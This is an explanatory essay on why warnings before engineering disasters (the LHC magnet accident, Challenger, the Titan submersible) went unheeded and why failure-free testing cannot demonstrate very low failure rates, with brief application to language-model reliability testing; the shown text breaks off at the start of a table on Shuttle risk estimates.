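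Engineers had to look for these gaps while the cable was not superconducting, so that some current would flow through the copper. In one such test, a perfect dipole joint would have a resistance of 9.45 micro-ohms, but some joints in one sector exceeded this by around 50 micro-ohms. Technicians repaired the worst ones, but CERN's *LHC to run at 3.5 TeV for early part of 2009-2010 run* (2009) reported that others still had too much resistance to run the collider at full energy.

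Repairing every joint that was unsafe at 5 TeV would have required warming up several sectors and delaying research until 2010. CERN chose instead to start in November 2009 at 3.5 TeV, half the design energy. At half the current, any remaining resistance produces a quarter as much heat, and the magnets store a quarter as much energy. The lower energy gave CERN some margin against defects it knew about but had not repaired.

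CERN also accepted a known weakness in the relief system when it restarted the collider. By October 2009, workers had fitted 732 of the planned 1,344 dipole and related ports. CERN's managers had considered fitting them in all eight sectors before the restart, which would have reduced the damage from another bad joint. They chose to fit them in four sectors first so that they could start the machine and find any other problems sooner.

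The permanent repair had to wait for a long shutdown that began in February 2013. CERN's *LHC consolidations* (2014) reported that technicians had added 27,000 shunts to the joints. A shunt is a small copper plate that bridges a possible gap, so current has another path if the cable quenches. *The main 2013-14 LHC consolidations* (2013) listed plans to rebuild 1,500 joints completely and fit the remaining 612 relief devices. The LHC restarted in 2015 at 6.5 TeV, still slightly below its design energy.

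### What staged commissioning achieved

Raising the current in steps limited the damage, because the sector held only a little over half the energy it would have stored at full current. The accident also happened before CERN had begun routine collisions. CERN said that its safety procedures had worked and that nobody had been at risk, but it later tightened them by closing and searching the affected areas before any test with enough current to cause a large helium release.

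Commissioning also revealed problems unrelated to the joint. The detectors in a dipole detected a quench by comparing the voltages across its two halves. If both halves quenched together, the voltages could rise equally, and the detectors could miss the quench. Engineers discovered this weakness during the 2008 tests and added detectors for this case. Cooling a sector also took about 30 days instead of the calculated 14, and the dipoles needed more practice quenches than expected.

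But raising the current in steps gave little protection against a sudden runaway. The joint produced only about 55% more heat at 8,700 amperes than at 7,000, yet it went from barely noticeable warming to destruction. Every sector except the one that failed had reached 9,310 amperes, with only one quench among them. That was useful evidence about the general design, but it could not show that every joint in the last sector was sound.

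The tests at 7,000 amperes had produced evidence of the fault while there was still time to repair it. To use it, CERN would have needed to predict how much each part of the sector should warm up, compare the readings with the prediction, and stop at any unexplained difference. NASA's post-launch assessment review includes a comparison of this kind before routine operations. At the LHC, the comparison would also have required steady cooling during each plateau. This would have taken extra time, but far less than the year lost to the accident.

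The accident also delayed the LHC's operation at its intended energy by several years. Physicists still made its best-known discovery, the Higgs boson, which they announced in July 2012 while the machine was running at little more than half its design energy. But they had to wait until 2015 to search for new particles at close to full energy.

Finding the bad joint on September 15 would have avoided the helium release and the displaced magnets. CERN would still have had to warm the sector, repair the joint and spend about a month cooling it again. It might then have treated the fault as one technician's mistake and continued towards 5 TeV. Engineers found the gaps in the copper because they inspected the joints much more closely while repairing the damaged sector, so a small repair could have left that more widespread defect in place.

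## Warnings that were recorded before the failure and not acted on

Before the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven, engineers had measured damage to the rubber seals of the booster rockets and had written that a leak could kill the crew. They recognised the damage as a warning, whereas nobody at the Large Hadron Collider recognised the temperature rise near the bad joint as one.

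A failure can be called unforeseen even when someone recorded a warning, because the warning may never reach the people who make the decision. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, testified that everyone knew about the damaged seals. But the chief of the Astronaut Office later called the booster joint "the secret seal", and *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, part of the presidential Rogers Commission's report, found that the senior officials above Mulloy did not know he had placed a formal constraint on launches.

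A review process can also lead people to treat a warning as resolved. Five days before the launch, an entry in Marshall's tracking system marked the seal problem as closed. Mulloy said the entry was a mistake, but it kept the problem off the list of open items for the last readiness review. The senior officials were unaware of the risk, which the engineers knew about but underestimated.

### The O-ring record

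Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments (a field joint), and putty shielded the rings from the burning fuel. At ignition, gas pressure was supposed to push the first ring into the gap and seal it, with the second ring as a backup. The designers expected the pressure to close the gap and did not expect hot gas to touch the rings.

The Rogers Commission's *An Accident Rooted in History* traces what NASA and the booster's maker, Morton Thiokol, learned about the joint and how they responded:

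| Date | What engineers found | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Under pressure, the joint opened instead of closing | Thiokol expected no serious problem, but a Marshall engineer called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable" |
| November 1981 | On the second Shuttle flight, hot gas ate 0.053 inches into a first ring | Nobody reported it at the next flight's top-level readiness review |
| 1982 | The second ring might not seal once the joint had opened | NASA reclassified the joint as having no backup, then waived the rule that required one |
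| February 1984 | Gas damaged rings in two joints on one flight | NASA accepted a predicted maximum loss of 0.090 inches, because a ring missing 0.095 inches had sealed in a laboratory |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, soot passed the first ring in two field joints | Thiokol judged the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | In a joint at the nozzle, a first ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed | Mulloy imposed the launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |

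The 1984 limit left a margin of 0.005 inches, or about 6%. The prediction also assumed that the first ring would seal, but in April 1985 one failed to seal and eroded by nearly twice the predicted maximum.

Marshall blamed the leak check, in which technicians pumped air between the rings before launch. At 100 pounds per square inch, the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing, so they raised the pressure for the nozzle joints to 200. But the air also blew holes in the putty, and jets of hot gas could reach the rings through these holes. Nozzle-ring damage had already risen from 12% of flights at 50 pounds per square inch to 56% at 100, and it rose to 88% at 200. Mulloy and Thiokol's engineers knew about this side effect but accepted it to make sure the rings could seal.

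In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the inquiry's report, the physicist Richard Feynman objected to treating each safe return as evidence that the next flight would be safe. On one flight, the gas had eroded a ring to a third of the depth at which one failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the ring to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. Although the bridge is still standing, the beam was not supposed to crack, so the designers have misunderstood something and cannot know how deep the next crack will go.

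Officials also had a formula for predicting O-ring erosion, but Feynman noted that some of the measurements used to fit it were twice what it predicted. If the same scatter applied to the predicted maximum of 0.090 inches, a ring could lose 0.180 inches. In tests, rings had sealed with cuts only up to 0.125 inches deep.

Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Past solid-fuel rockets had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 24, although Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection might bring this below 1 in 100. Engineers also disagreed about the chance that the Shuttle's main engines would fail, which the manufacturer's engineers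 put at 1 in 10,000 and those at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center put at 1 in 300. NASA's later risk assessments put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100.

### The argument about temperature

On the afternoon before the launch, forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. Cold rubber is stiffer and springs back more slowly. In 1985, Thiokol had squeezed O-rings between metal plates and then moved the plates apart about as fast as the joint opened. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

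In a telephone conference that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. Participants pointed out that soot had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, replied that much more soot had got through on the colder flight, but he could not quantify his concern when asked. Mulloy rejected the reasoning, and another Marshall official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, though he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol's managers then talked privately for about half an hour, overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

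Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, first presented the recommendation to wait, then changed his mind. He later explained, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Readiness reviews normally required Thiokol to prove that the booster was safe. The data were inconclusive, so the result depended largely on who had to prove their case.

That night, the managers compared only the flights on which field joints had suffered damage. There were seven, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, and they showed no clear pattern. The pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included:

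| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

One of the 20 warmer flights lost its boosters at sea, so engineers could inspect only 23 flights in all. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest would all be among the seven damaged ones is

7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20 ≈ 0.004, or about 1 in 250.

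The leak check complicates this comparison, because all four cold flights came after technicians had raised its pressure for the field joints to 200 pounds per square inch. Of the 15 flights from then on, all four cold ones and two of the 11 warmer ones had damage. If damage were unrelated to temperature, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the six damaged ones would be 1 in 91, so the difference in pressure does not explain the pattern.

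The result depends more on which joints are counted. If damage to nozzle joints is included, 10 of the 19 warmer flights that engineers could inspect had damage, and the chance of damage on all four cold flights rises to about 11%. But Thiokol's engineers had identified the field joints as the greater danger months before the accident, which is a reason to count them separately that doesn't depend on hindsight.

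Other evidence favoured the launch. Three booster motors had fired on the ground at between 40°F and 49°F without damage, although they lay horizontally and had not gone through the same leak check. Data from earlier flights could not give a reliable probability of failure at 31°F, the joint's temperature at launch, because the coldest earlier flight had been 22 degrees warmer. But plotting all the flights would have undermined the argument that temperature made no difference, and neither NASA nor Thiokol did this.

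### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the accident in 1986 and published *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996. She concluded that the accident came from "mistake, not misconduct". Many people had taken the inquiry to show that managers knowingly broke rules to keep to the schedule.

She called the process the normalization of deviance. Engineers find a departure from the design, examine it, judge it acceptable and record the decision. At the next review they compare new damage with what they accepted last time instead of the original requirement, which for the O-rings was no damage at all. After several rounds NASA was accepting erosion of up to 0.090 inches, a limit nobody had ever proposed for a new design.

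In Vaughan's account, people held the required reviews, filed the reports, signed the waivers and believed they were working safely. They differed from people who knowingly break a rule, who still recognise the standard and usually have a reason to hide what they did. Punishing rule-breakers would therefore do little to stop what Vaughan describes. Reviewers would help more by comparing each new result with the original requirement and asking what new evidence justified the difference.

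The philosopher Robert Allinson, in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, criticised Vaughan for presenting the launch as the routine work of administrators who were merely following bureaucratic habit. The record partly supports him. NASA's own rules required Marshall to report a launch constraint to managers at the next level, who apparently never heard of it. On the night before the launch, two engineers argued against it until they saw that nobody was listening, so the people involved no longer shared one view of what was acceptable. Vaughan's account explains that night less well than the years of gradual acceptance before it.

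### The Titan submersible, 2023

The submersible Titan carried paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, 3,880 metres down, where the water pressure is about 380 times that of the air at sea level. It imploded on June 18, 2023, killing all five people on board, including Stockton Rush, a co-founder of its operator, OceanGate. Titan's pressure hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder with a titanium ring glued to each end and a titanium dome bolted to each ring.

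A shipbuilder or submersible maker can have an independent classification society check the design, materials and construction against published rules, and then inspect the vessel in service. OceanGate did not have Titan classed. In *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), the US National Transportation Safety Board named weak regulations and voluntary guidance as contributing causes. It also found that OceanGate had not tested the hull enough to know its real strength, which was probably well below the company's target.

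OceanGate relied instead on acoustic sensors to detect cracking in the hull and strain gauges to measure how much it deformed under pressure. The company had acted on a warning before, when it retired an earlier hull after finding a crack in it during a 2019 inspection.

On July 15, 2022, at the end of dive 80, people heard a loud bang. Both kinds of sensor recorded it, as Fortune (2024) reported from a Coast Guard hearing. The NTSB concluded that layers of the carbon fibre had probably separated, which engineers call delamination. Delamination makes a wall much easier to buckle, because resistance to bending grows with the cube of thickness. As a rough illustration, if a wall splits into two equal layers that slide freely over each other, the pair keeps only

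2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4

of the original wall's stiffness against bending.

The bang alone was ambiguous, but the strain readings also shifted after dive 80. An undamaged hull should deform by about the same amount each time it reaches a given depth. Investigators could see the shift by comparing dive 75 with the dives after the bang. The NTSB concluded that OceanGate should have taken Titan out of service immediately, and that the company did not realise this because it had analysed the data badly.

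OceanGate kept diving, and Titan suffered further damage of unknown origin after dive 82. The company stored Titan improperly between the 2022 and 2023 seasons and did no preventive maintenance, according to HSToday. Titan imploded on dive 88. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* adds that nobody had tested whether the acoustic system would consistently give enough warning for the submersible to reach the surface.

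Titan is a weaker example of normalization of deviance than Challenger. *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (U.S. Coast Guard, 2025) called the deaths preventable. *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight* (Deliso, 2025) reported that Rush had ignored repeated warnings. The NTSB emphasized what the company did not know more than these sources did. The accounts are compatible, since OceanGate's own decisions about testing and outside review were part of the reason it did not know about the damage.

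### The hindsight objection

Every complex system has unresolved problems and worried engineers. After an accident, investigators search the files for warnings about the part that failed and usually find some, but they rarely search the files of systems that worked. A list of ignored warnings may therefore show only that warnings are common.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people judge an outcome to have been more likely once they know it happened. He gave people a description of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of about 34%, while those he had told that the British won gave it about 57%. The second group also thought the facts pointing towards a British victory were more relevant. In another experiment, he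 asked people to answer as if they did not know the result, but knowing it still influenced their answers.

With Ruth Beyth, he also asked students to estimate the chances of various events during President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. An engineer who says after an accident that he always expected it may be sincere but wrong about what he believed at the time.

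Fischhoff's results are a good reason to distrust the feeling that an accident was obvious, but they do not show that any particular warning was weak. To judge a warning's strength, investigators need to know how often similar warnings appear when nothing fails. If four of an agency's 200 projects fail and investigators find an overruled safety memo in all four, they still need to know how many of the other 196 projects had one.

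| Successful projects with a similar memo | All projects with a memo | Share of those that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 150 of 196 | 154 | 2.6% |
| 10 of 196 | 14 | 29% |

The four failures look the same in both cases, but given the overall failure rate of 2%, a memo barely helps predict failure in the first case and is a serious warning in the second.

Nobody appears to have made such a count for large engineering projects, but the Shuttle's history provides part of one. Feynman examined the main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, and found that standards had slipped there too. Engineers had originally required two sample engines to run for twice the permitted time without failing. For some turbine blades, they later permitted running times as long as one that had already produced cracks, arguing that only a complete fracture counted as a failure. Feynman took this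 as evidence of a wider weakness at NASA. The engines' record also shows that an organisation can relax its standards for years without an accident, so slipping standards alone don't reliably predict when one will happen.

Some specific warnings were also not borne out, or not immediately. On the day of the Challenger launch, Rockwell, which built the orbiter, was concerned that ice on the launch pad made it unsafe to fly, but the inquiry traced the accident to the booster joint. In July 1985 Boisjoly had warned his employer, Morton Thiokol, that it risked losing a flight without immediate action. Five more Shuttle missions then flew safely before the accident.

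The objection is therefore sound against any argument that merely counts ignored warnings, but it is much weaker against the engineers' advice the night before the launch, which they gave before anyone knew the outcome. They named the part, explained how cold would affect it and proposed a temperature limit. To justify a delay, NASA only needed to believe that the risk outweighed the drawbacks of waiting, even if disaster was unlikely. Mulloy thought those drawbacks were serious, and complained that the limit could prevent launches until April. But NASA could have waited for one warmer day without adopting 53°F as a permanent rule.

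### What independence changes

Independent reviewers have less to lose by reporting bad news. In 1980, a committee NASA set up to review the whole Shuttle raised several doubts about the booster joint. It pointed out that the leak check pushed the first O-ring in the wrong direction and asked for full-scale tests, including motor firings at temperatures from 40°F to 90°F.

NASA replied that tests already done or under way met the intent of these requests, and the committee accepted the joint as satisfactory. In 1983 a senior official signed the waiver for the missing backup seal, later citing the committee's review as his reason. The committee had found real weaknesses but did not insist on the tests, and its approval made the joint look safer than the evidence justified.

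Independent reviewers can also lack the information they need. In February 1985, NASA's top-level review received a one-page version of Thiokol's 18-page O-ring analysis, and that page did not mention temperature. An outsider who read only that page would have known no more than the managers did. Independent reviewers can also share the mistaken beliefs of their whole profession. In the case of the Comet, both de Havilland and the Air Registration Board trusted the double-pressure test.

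A classification society could have refused to certify Titan until OceanGate had demonstrated the hull's strength. It might not have known about the bang on dive 80 unless the company had to report such events and hand over the strain data. It would also have needed the power to stop further dives while it examined the hull.

NASA found independent safety oversight hard to maintain. *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* (Jones, 2019) quotes the board that investigated the loss of Columbia in 2003. The board found that the Challenger inquiry's recommendations had centred on the lack of such oversight, and that NASA's response had not met their intent.

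## Why successful tests cannot show a very low failure rate

The Space Shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew before the Challenger accident. Working engineers estimated the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers estimated it at 1 in 100,000. The flight record could not settle which estimate was right, because 24 safe flights in a row were likely under both. The chance of such a record was 0.99²⁴, or about 79%, under the engineers' estimate and more than 99.9% under the managers'.

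### The rule of three

Let p be the probability of failure in one trial. If p stays the same and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

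p ≈ 3/n.

The rule of three states that after n independent trials without failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. For the 24 Shuttle flights, the bound is about 12%, or one loss in eight flights. To support the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 from flights alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 launches without a loss.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% means a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every trial. It doesn't mean the system is 95% likely to be better than the bound, because that probability also depends on what engineers knew before the test.

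The bound is very loose when testers make only a few trials, as they often do with AI models. After three tries without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 63% (the approximation 3/n is too crude for so few tries). A prompt that draws an unsafe answer one time in ten will pass three tries 73% of the time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that prompts classed as safe after a few tries often failed intermittently when testers repeated them more. This happened even at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove most of the randomness from a model's answers.

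### Seventy sample joints

One bad soldered joint wrecked part of the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, although the witness samples, extra joints made for inspection, were in order. Suppose inspectors test 70 such samples and find them all good. The 95% upper bound on the defect rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/70) ≈ 4.2%,

or some 420 bad joints in 10,000. Charifoulline, Bednarek and colleagues (2017), in *Resistance of splices in the LHC Main Superconducting Magnet Circuits at 1.9 K*, put the real number of joints at 10,306, while their conference abstract of the same title gives 10,170. With either count the bound is about 430.

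Sampling more joints would not have helped much. If only one joint were bad, inspectors would have to test a random 95% of all the joints to have a 95% chance of finding it. The monitors that CERN fitted to every length of busbar after the accident were more useful, because they let engineers calculate the average joint resistance in each length to within about 0.05 nano-ohms. The engineers chose 15 lengths to redo, and every one contained at least one joint with a significant defect, such as missing solder. If those 15 lengths held one bad joint each and there were no others, a random sample of 70 joints would have missed all 15 about 90% of the time.

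Technicians also made the witness samples separately, so the rule of three bounds the defect rate among the samples, and it applies to the installed joints only if both were made in the same way. This mattered for the second defect, the gaps in the copper. *Towards a Consolidation of LHC Superconducting Splices for 7 TeV Operation*, a CERN conference paper, linked the limit on the collider's energy to about 15% of the original joints, whose copper had poor electrical continuity. If inspectors had tested the copper in 70 randomly chosen installed joints, their chance of missing every bad one would have been 0.85⁷⁰, or about 1 in 87,000. A sample of 70 was therefore large enough to reveal the defect, but only if the joints came from the tunnel and the test checked the copper.

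### One failure in a billion hours

Some systems need failure rates far lower than any of these. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement for airliners of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. Even this requirement allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

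By the rule of three, engineers would need three billion hours of testing without a failure. There are about 8,766 hours in a year:

| Target: at most one failure in | Failure-free testing needed | With one copy on test | With 1,000 copies on test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 million hours | 3 million hours | 340 years | 4 months |
| 1 billion hours | 3 billion hours | 340,000 years | 340 years |

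If the system fails once during the test, the requirement rises from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion.

Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion by calculating how long a tester would wait to see a failure. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The first failure would take about 114,000 years on average with ten copies on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies.

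Testers can save time if they can run the software faster than it runs in service. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program receives one input a day in service and a tester can try ten a second, the test would take about 16 months instead of a million years. But a flight-control computer already handles ten or more inputs a second, so testers can't run it much faster. They also have to check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

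Computers are much faster than they were in 1993, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that engineers can now simulate very long tests. But they point out that other doubts become more important. The simulation may be wrong, or the program that checks the answers (the oracle) may accept bad ones. If the oracle cannot recognise a kind of failure, even a billion successful runs provide no evidence about it.

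### Repairing faults and voting between versions

Engineers normally repair each fault they find, so the failure rate falls as testing goes on. Butler and Finelli tried to use this reliability growth as a shortcut by extrapolating the trend in data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, 23 repairs would bring it to the required level, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

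Progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini examined a command and control system in which, after 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. A study of nine large IBM products found that about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) uses this to show why counting repaired faults is misleading. Removing 100 such faults prevents one failure every 50 years, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long period of testing can give confidence that it hasn't.

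Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, that is one failure in about 90 million hours, a rate calculated without testing the system for that long.

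But the calculation multiplies probabilities as if the versions failed independently, and it can go wrong just as it can for two cooling pumps that share a power supply. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that this happens because some inputs are harder than others, so if the first team's program fails on an input, the second team's is more likely to fail on it too.

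Engineers could try to measure how often versions fail together, but this would again require a very long test. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, they would coincide about once in 10 billion hours, but they might actually coincide once in 10 million. A 100-year test would then have about a 92% chance of showing no coincidence, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. Voting between versions can still make software more reliable, but it is difficult to show that the software has become reliable enough.

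### What prior knowledge adds

Before engineers test a system, they have usually reviewed its design, tested its parts and perhaps built similar systems. Bayes' rule combines this knowledge with the test results by giving more weight to failure rates that would make those results more likely.

Suppose engineers are 90% sure that some software is good, meaning that it fails less than once in a billion hours. If it is bad, they think, it fails about once in 10,000 hours. They run it for 10,000 hours without a failure. Good software would almost certainly pass, and bad software would pass about 37% of the time, so the probability that it is good becomes

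0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37) ≈ 96%.

The result depends heavily on how bad the bad software would be, and on the engineers' starting belief:

| If bad, the software fails about once in | Probability it is good, starting from 90% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 10,000 hours | 96% | 73% |
| 1 million hours | 90.1% | 50.2% |

The test reliably rules out software that fails once every thousand hours, but it barely distinguishes one failure in a million hours from one in a billion, because software with either rate would almost certainly pass. In the last row, nearly all the final confidence predates the test.

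Littlewood and Strigini make the same point with a full range of possible failure rates. If an observer starts by giving every rate equal weight, then after any period without failure, the software has an even chance of running for as long again. They admit that such complete ignorance is unrealistic, so they also give an example in which the observer starts with some confidence in the software. To conclude after a thousand hours without failure that it had an even chance of running for a million, the observer had to start by giving it a 46% chance of doing so.

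One thing that could justify a strong starting belief is the record of the methods used to build the system. If engineers knew nothing about the methods at the start, and all n projects that used them succeeded, the probability that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, this is 11/12, or 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the new system misses its target. That is too high for software that might crash an airliner. The formula also assumes that all the projects are alike and that somebody has confirmed each success, which takes years of use for very reliable systems.

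This assumption is weakest for a first-of-kind system. Engineers may have a good estimate of how often earlier projects succeeded, but the new project may be too different for that estimate to apply. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether building software that lands an aircraft automatically is similar to building software that carries the pilot's commands to the wings, and note that nobody has a convincing measure of this similarity. The more a design differs from earlier ones, the less their record supports a strong prior, and the more its builders have to rely on tests.

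### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayes' rule normally requires a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. Few engineers could justify one, and when a test produces no failures, details that they chose for convenience can determine the answer. Conservative Bayesian inference is a reply to this problem. Zhao and colleagues, who apply it to self-driving cars, use only the beliefs that an assessor can defend:

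1. The assessor states a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate meets an engineering goal.
2. Infinitely many complete priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the lowest final confidence in the claim the assessor wants to make.
3. The assessor reports that lowest figure, so filling in the missing details differently could only raise it.

If the claim is that the failure probability is below p, and the test produced no failures, the worst prior puts the favourable 90% exactly at the goal and the remaining 10% just above p. Assuming that a bad system would be terrible is less cautious, because a terrible system would probably have failed in the test, so a clean result counts heavily against it. A system only slightly worse than p is the hardest to tell from a good one. Zhao and colleagues warn that careless attempts at caution can produce too much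 confidence. In the table above, for example, the engineers who feared a failure every thousand hours ended up the most certain.

Let θ be the assessor's starting confidence, and let the goal be much stricter than p. After n clean trials, the lowest final confidence is about

θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ).

Setting this to 95% gives the amount of testing needed:

| Starting confidence in the goal | Clean trials needed | For one failure in a billion hours |
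|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.75/p | 85,000 years |
| 50% | 2.9/p | 340,000 years |
| 10% | 5.1/p | 590,000 years |

Strong prior knowledge cuts the required testing to a quarter of what the rule of three gives. For a target of one failure in 10,000 hours, that means 7,500 hours instead of 30,000, which might make the test affordable for a company. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, the reduction makes no practical difference, because 750 million hours of testing is still infeasible. An assessor with weak prior confidence needs more testing than the rule of three suggests, and the builders of a first-of-kind system are likely to have weak prior confidence.

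For self-driving cars, the starting confidence might come from a simple safety system that can stop the car and that engineers can check by conventional methods. Zhao and colleagues consider a target of one fatality in 10 billion miles. Even with 90% starting confidence, a company would need to drive about 7.5 billion miles without a death. When Zhao and colleagues wrote, Waymo had driven a little over 20 million miles on public roads. They accept that some targets will remain too high to verify.

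The method can also allow for doubt about whether the trials are independent. This can matter because 2,000 trials that tend to succeed or fail together may provide far less evidence than 2,000 independent ones. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) includes this doubt in the assessment and derives cautious bounds for failure-free tests.

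A system can still be very reliable even if tests cannot show it in advance. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes out of service a year. But people learned this from long use of many copies, and could not have shown it beforehand. One response is to demand less of any single system. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, designers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail on fewer than one demand in 10,000, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate equipment. Aviation authorities instead certified software on evidence of good practice, without asking for a failure probability. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this does not show that the software meets the stated requirement. By 2011, others were citing their argument to defend the aviation approach, on the grounds that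 there is no point in asking for a failure probability that nobody can demonstrate.

### Failure types nobody has seen yet

The rule of three applies to a test with no failures. When tests do produce failures, engineers can ask how likely the next one is to be of a new type. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out an estimate during their wartime codebreaking, and Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is

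probability that the next observation is of a new type ≈ N₁ / N,

where N is the number of observations and N₁ is the number of types seen exactly once.

We can see why it works by treating each observation in turn as if it had come last. An observation would then be a surprise if its type appeared only once in the record. This is true of N₁ of the N observations, so the share of surprises is N₁/N.

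Suppose engineers run a system 10,000 times and record 200 failures. They sort these into 21 types, nine that occurred repeatedly and 12 that occurred only once. About 12/200, or 6%, of future failures should be of types nobody has seen. The chance that any given run fails in one of these unseen ways is about 12/10,000, or 0.12%. Even if the engineers repair all 21 known types perfectly and introduce no new faults, the system should still fail from unseen types about once in 830 runs, or about 1,200 times in a million.

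The estimate doesn't measure how serious those failures will be or how many unseen types they will come from. It also depends on how finely the engineers sort failures. If they put every sensor problem into one type, fewer types will appear only once and the estimate will fall. If no type appears exactly once, the estimate is zero, which only means that new types are probably rare.

The most important assumption is that future use resembles the test sample. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 runs took place in the cold, and that all 12 of the failure types seen only once came from those runs. New types would then appear on about 1.2% of runs in the cold. If the system spends half its working life in the cold instead of a tenth, new types will appear on about 0.6% of all runs, five times the original estimate. If the engineers never tested the system in the cold, they have no basis for estimating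 the rate there.

The same assumption causes problems for tests of language models. Zhao argues that a model's reliability depends on who uses it, because two people can give the same model very different tasks. Developers also look for faults by choosing difficult or suspicious prompts, which helps them find failures but gives a poor estimate of how often users will meet them. Deployment simulation, which replays earlier user conversations with a new model, gives a more realistic sample, although the number of conversations limits how rare a failure it can detect. Testers who oversample hard cases can correct their estimates by weighting each result by how often such cases occur in use, but for a new kind of product they may have to guess those frequencies until people start using it.

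## How much risk estimates made before first use have left out

When engineers cannot run a new system often enough to measure its failure rate, they rely on a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which leaves out any scenario nobody listed. Once the system has been in use for years, analysts can estimate how far off the assessment was.

Benjamin and colleagues did this for spacecraft, rockets and nuclear reactors in a study that NASA funded. They express the result as a ratio:

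K = total risk / known risk.

The known risk is what a detailed probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) would have given at the time. The total risk also includes unknown and underappreciated risks. K is the total risk divided by the known risk, so if K is 5, the missed risks were four times as large as the known ones. The study calls the ratio of missed to known risk, K − 1, the margin ratio.

The study uses a ratio because safety improvements often protect against more than the kind of accident that prompted them. After the loss of Columbia, NASA began photographing the Shuttle in orbit to look for foam damage, and the same photographs could reveal damage from micrometeoroids. Reducing the known risks therefore tends to reduce the missed ones too, unless the improvement is very narrow.

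### The Space Shuttle in hindsight

When the Shuttle first flew in April 1981, NASA assured the public that it was as safe as a Boeing 747, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. Specialists gave very different estimates over the years:

| Year | Who made the estimate, and how | Chance of losing the crew on one flight |
|---|---|---|
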